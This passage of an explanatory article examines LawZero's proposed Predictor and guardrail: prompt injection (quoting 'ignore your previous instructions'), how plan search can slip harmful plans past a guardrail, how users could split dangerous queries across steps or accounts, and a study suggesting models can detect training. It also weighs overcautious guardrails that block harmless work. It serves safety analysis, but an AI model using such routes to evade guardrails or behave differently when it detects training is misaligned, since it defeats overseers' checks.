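The formal paper requires audited criteria for every choice the scaffold makes, including the choice among self-fulfilling forecasts. The system may use tools only to reduce the error in its answer to the current question. Before the Predictor reads a new document, the system must label it in the same way as the training data. Bengio and colleagues expect this to give only partial protection against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a web page that an AI will read. The Predictor would treat "ignore your previous instructions" as evidence that somebody wrote those words.

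Safety rules are often ambiguous, so the guardrail has to account for several readings. Suppose a city's gardening agent must not damage protected trees. The guardrail assigns a 97% probability that "protected" means on an official list, and 3% that it means over a century old. The agent proposes to fell a 150-year-old oak that isn't on the list. Felling it has a 3% probability of breaking the rule, so a guardrail with a 5% limit allows it. A stricter guardrail, which Bengio and colleagues also describe, blocks any action that would be harmful on any plausible reading. It would save the oak if 3% counts as plausible, but it would also block a good deal of harmless work.

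A guardrail that rarely makes mistakes can also fail when the scaffold searches through many plans. In 2025 Bengio and colleagues warned that selecting plans that are likely to succeed could resemble reward maximisation and lead to the same problems. Suppose a guardrail mistakenly passes only one harmful plan in 1,000. If the scaffold considers a million harmful plans, about 1,000 will pass. If harmful plans tend to achieve the goal better than harmless ones, as in the theatre example, the scaffold will probably choose one of those 1,000. This can happen even if neither the Predictor nor the scaffold is deceptive. Designers therefore have to limit the search or make the guardrail's error rate much lower.

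Bengio and colleagues also require the guardrail to be at least as capable as the AI it checks, because otherwise a clever agent could find plans whose dangers the guardrail doesn't understand. This requirement makes the guardrail expensive, and it means LawZero can't use a Predictor that is a few years behind the most advanced agents to protect people from them.

### The harm bound and its main condition

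*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (UAI 2025) makes the mathematical case for a cautious guardrail. It sets a minimum that the posterior probability of the true theory is unlikely ever to fall below. The guardrail uses the highest estimate of harm from any theory whose posterior is above that minimum. This estimate is therefore very likely to be at least as high as the true probability of harm, however long the system runs and even if the observations aren't independent.

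Suppose three theories remain plausible for a proposed action.

| Probability of the theory | Probability of harm if it is true |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.1% |
| 9% | 2% |
| 1% | 60% |

The average probability of harm is about 0.9%, so a guardrail that uses the average and a limit of 1% allows the action. The cautious guardrail uses 60% and blocks it. This prevents a disaster if the third theory is true, but 99 times out of 100 the theory is false and the caution was unnecessary. The problem grows with the number of theories. If a theory needs a probability of only one in 100,000 to qualify, as many as 100,000 theories could qualify, and each could block an action that all the others considered safe.

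*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, a critique of the bound, focuses on the requirement that the true theory be among those the system considers, which statisticians call realizability. If the true theory is missing, the bound gives no protection at all. Suppose a warehouse plans to store two chemicals side by side, and none of the guardrail's theories includes a reaction between them. Every theory might put the chance of a fire at 0.1% when it is really 30%, so even the highest estimate would be 0.1%. More data from warehouses that keep the chemicals apart wouldn't reveal the mistake.

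The critique calls the argument circular. Someone could confirm that the condition holds for a system with open-ended uses only by checking that its model of the world is adequate wherever harm is possible, and anyone who could do that would hardly need the bound. This objection is serious when the bound is used as a general guarantee. It is weaker for a narrow system, such as one that controls a well-understood machine, because engineers can list the ways the machine might fail and test whether the theories cover them.

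In principle, a system could meet the condition by considering every possible computer program as a theory. This would also satisfy another condition from the critique, that the theories be countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. In practice, a guardrail can only use the theories that its generator has found. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues compared this search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher can make good guesses about where to look, but can't be sure of having found every mountain without visiting every spot. Bengio and colleagues would at least give the system all the theories that human scientists have already proposed.

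According to the critique, the case for a Predictor without goals applies only to the Predictor as it leaves training. No theorem about training can show that nobody will later put it in a scaffold that runs it in a loop and gives it a goal. Keeping it out of such scaffolds is a "governance commitment", which depends on people and institutions.

Bengio and colleagues agree with the critique about the limits of the mathematics. Their formal paper excludes deliberate misuse and the safety of agents built on the Predictor, and leaves open whether the guarantees hold when several Predictors interact. The bound on dangerous Predictors doesn't rule out misuse either, since a dishonest owner can still use an honest Predictor. Still, the critique's point applies to nearly every machine component. For example, a proof that a brake works doesn't show that the driver will use it. With today's agents,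 people have to worry about both the operators' goals and the goals the model has developed, and a Predictor without goals would remove the second worry.

### Limits on who may ask what

If the boundary depends on governance, someone has to decide who may use the Predictor and for what. LawZero plans to stop members of the public from asking it what agents would do, which would block the most obvious way of making it into an agent.

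However, the theatre's scaffold can submit statements of fact, such as "If the theatre cuts its prices by a third, every ticket will sell", and compare their probabilities, without ever querying the Predictor about what an agent would do. LawZero's example of a dangerous query, about whether certain steps would produce a toxin, has the same form. Banning queries of this form would make the Predictor useless for medicine and engineering, where people mostly want to know what will happen if they do something.

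A cap on the number of questions wouldn't help much either. Suppose a plan has ten steps with ten options at each. Checking every complete plan would take 10 billion questions. But a user could choose one step at a time, asking how likely final success is under each option and taking the best, which would require only 100 questions. This method can miss the best plan, but it will often find a good one.

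The guardrail is more likely to work if it has access to a user's earlier questions, which the formal paper allows. It might then detect that 100 harmless-looking questions add up to the recipe for a weapon. A determined user could spread them over several accounts, so the operator would also have to check identities. All of these measures work only while the operator runs the system. A thief who copied the weights could run the Predictor without the guardrail, so the weights need the same protection as those of any other powerful model.

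### What LawZero has built

By late 2026 LawZero had published much more theory than experimental evidence. Its formal paper specifies what the program that labels the training data must do, but doesn't provide a finished program. Bengio and colleagues favour certain methods for generating theories, but noted in 2025 that researchers had so far used them only in particular fields, with theories short enough for a fairly small neural network to write. They had not yet shown that these methods work at the scale of the leading models.

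In late November 2026, LawZero's research page listed one experimental study, by Damiano Fornasiere and colleagues. They switched off parts of language models' internal activity, or added random noise to it, while the models processed a particular sentence. They then asked the models which sentence had been disturbed. Models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion weights, could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

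Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network in the same way during training, so the researchers suggest a model might be able to detect that it is in training. This is a reason to distrust safety tests that assume a model can't tell whether it is in training. The research gives no evidence about whether LawZero's method works, because none of these models was a Scientist AI.

Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reported in July that LawZero had about 40 staff and hoped to have 100 within a year. It had not decided what its product would be, but it first wanted to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. Catherine Saine, its vice-president of development and operations, thought LawZero might eventually offer a complete alternative to ChatGPT or Claude. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a favourable magazine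 article of November 2026, says LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail.

A successful demonstration might provide little evidence about the theory. The short-term plan in 2025 was to make a guardrail by adapting an existing language model, which Bengio and colleagues described as not perfectly reliable. Such a guardrail could be useful, and companies could compare it with their existing safety filters. But the formal guarantees cover only a Predictor trained from scratch, so LawZero has to train one by the new method to test those guarantees.

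### The pressure towards agents

The same plan assumes that companies will keep building agents. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues explained why they expected this, citing an estimate that human-level AI would be worth about 10 quadrillion US dollars and noting that governments also see military advantages in it. Competition between companies and between countries favours systems that can do more by themselves. In their view, only global coordination can stop this race, though countries might agree on limits more easily if they could get many of the benefits of AI from safer systems.

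Some commercial pressure runs in the other direction. Patriquin reports that major insurers have balked at covering losses caused by AI, and that one market research firm expects annual sales of AI safety and security products to reach US$21 billion by 2035. Companies that can't insure their agents have a good reason to buy guardrails. But this demand is for safer agents and grows as agents spread, so it gives nobody a reason to use a predictor instead.

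Customers will also want the guardrail to interrupt harmless work as little as possible. If it wrongly blocks 2% of harmless actions, an agent that needs 100 actions to finish a job has only a 13% chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of finishing without an interruption. A customer losing work to a faster competitor will be tempted to raise the limit on acceptable risk, or to switch the guardrail off for routine jobs. LawZero said in July 2026 that it was researching agents built around the Predictor. The safety of those agents will depend partly on who is allowed to change the risk limit.
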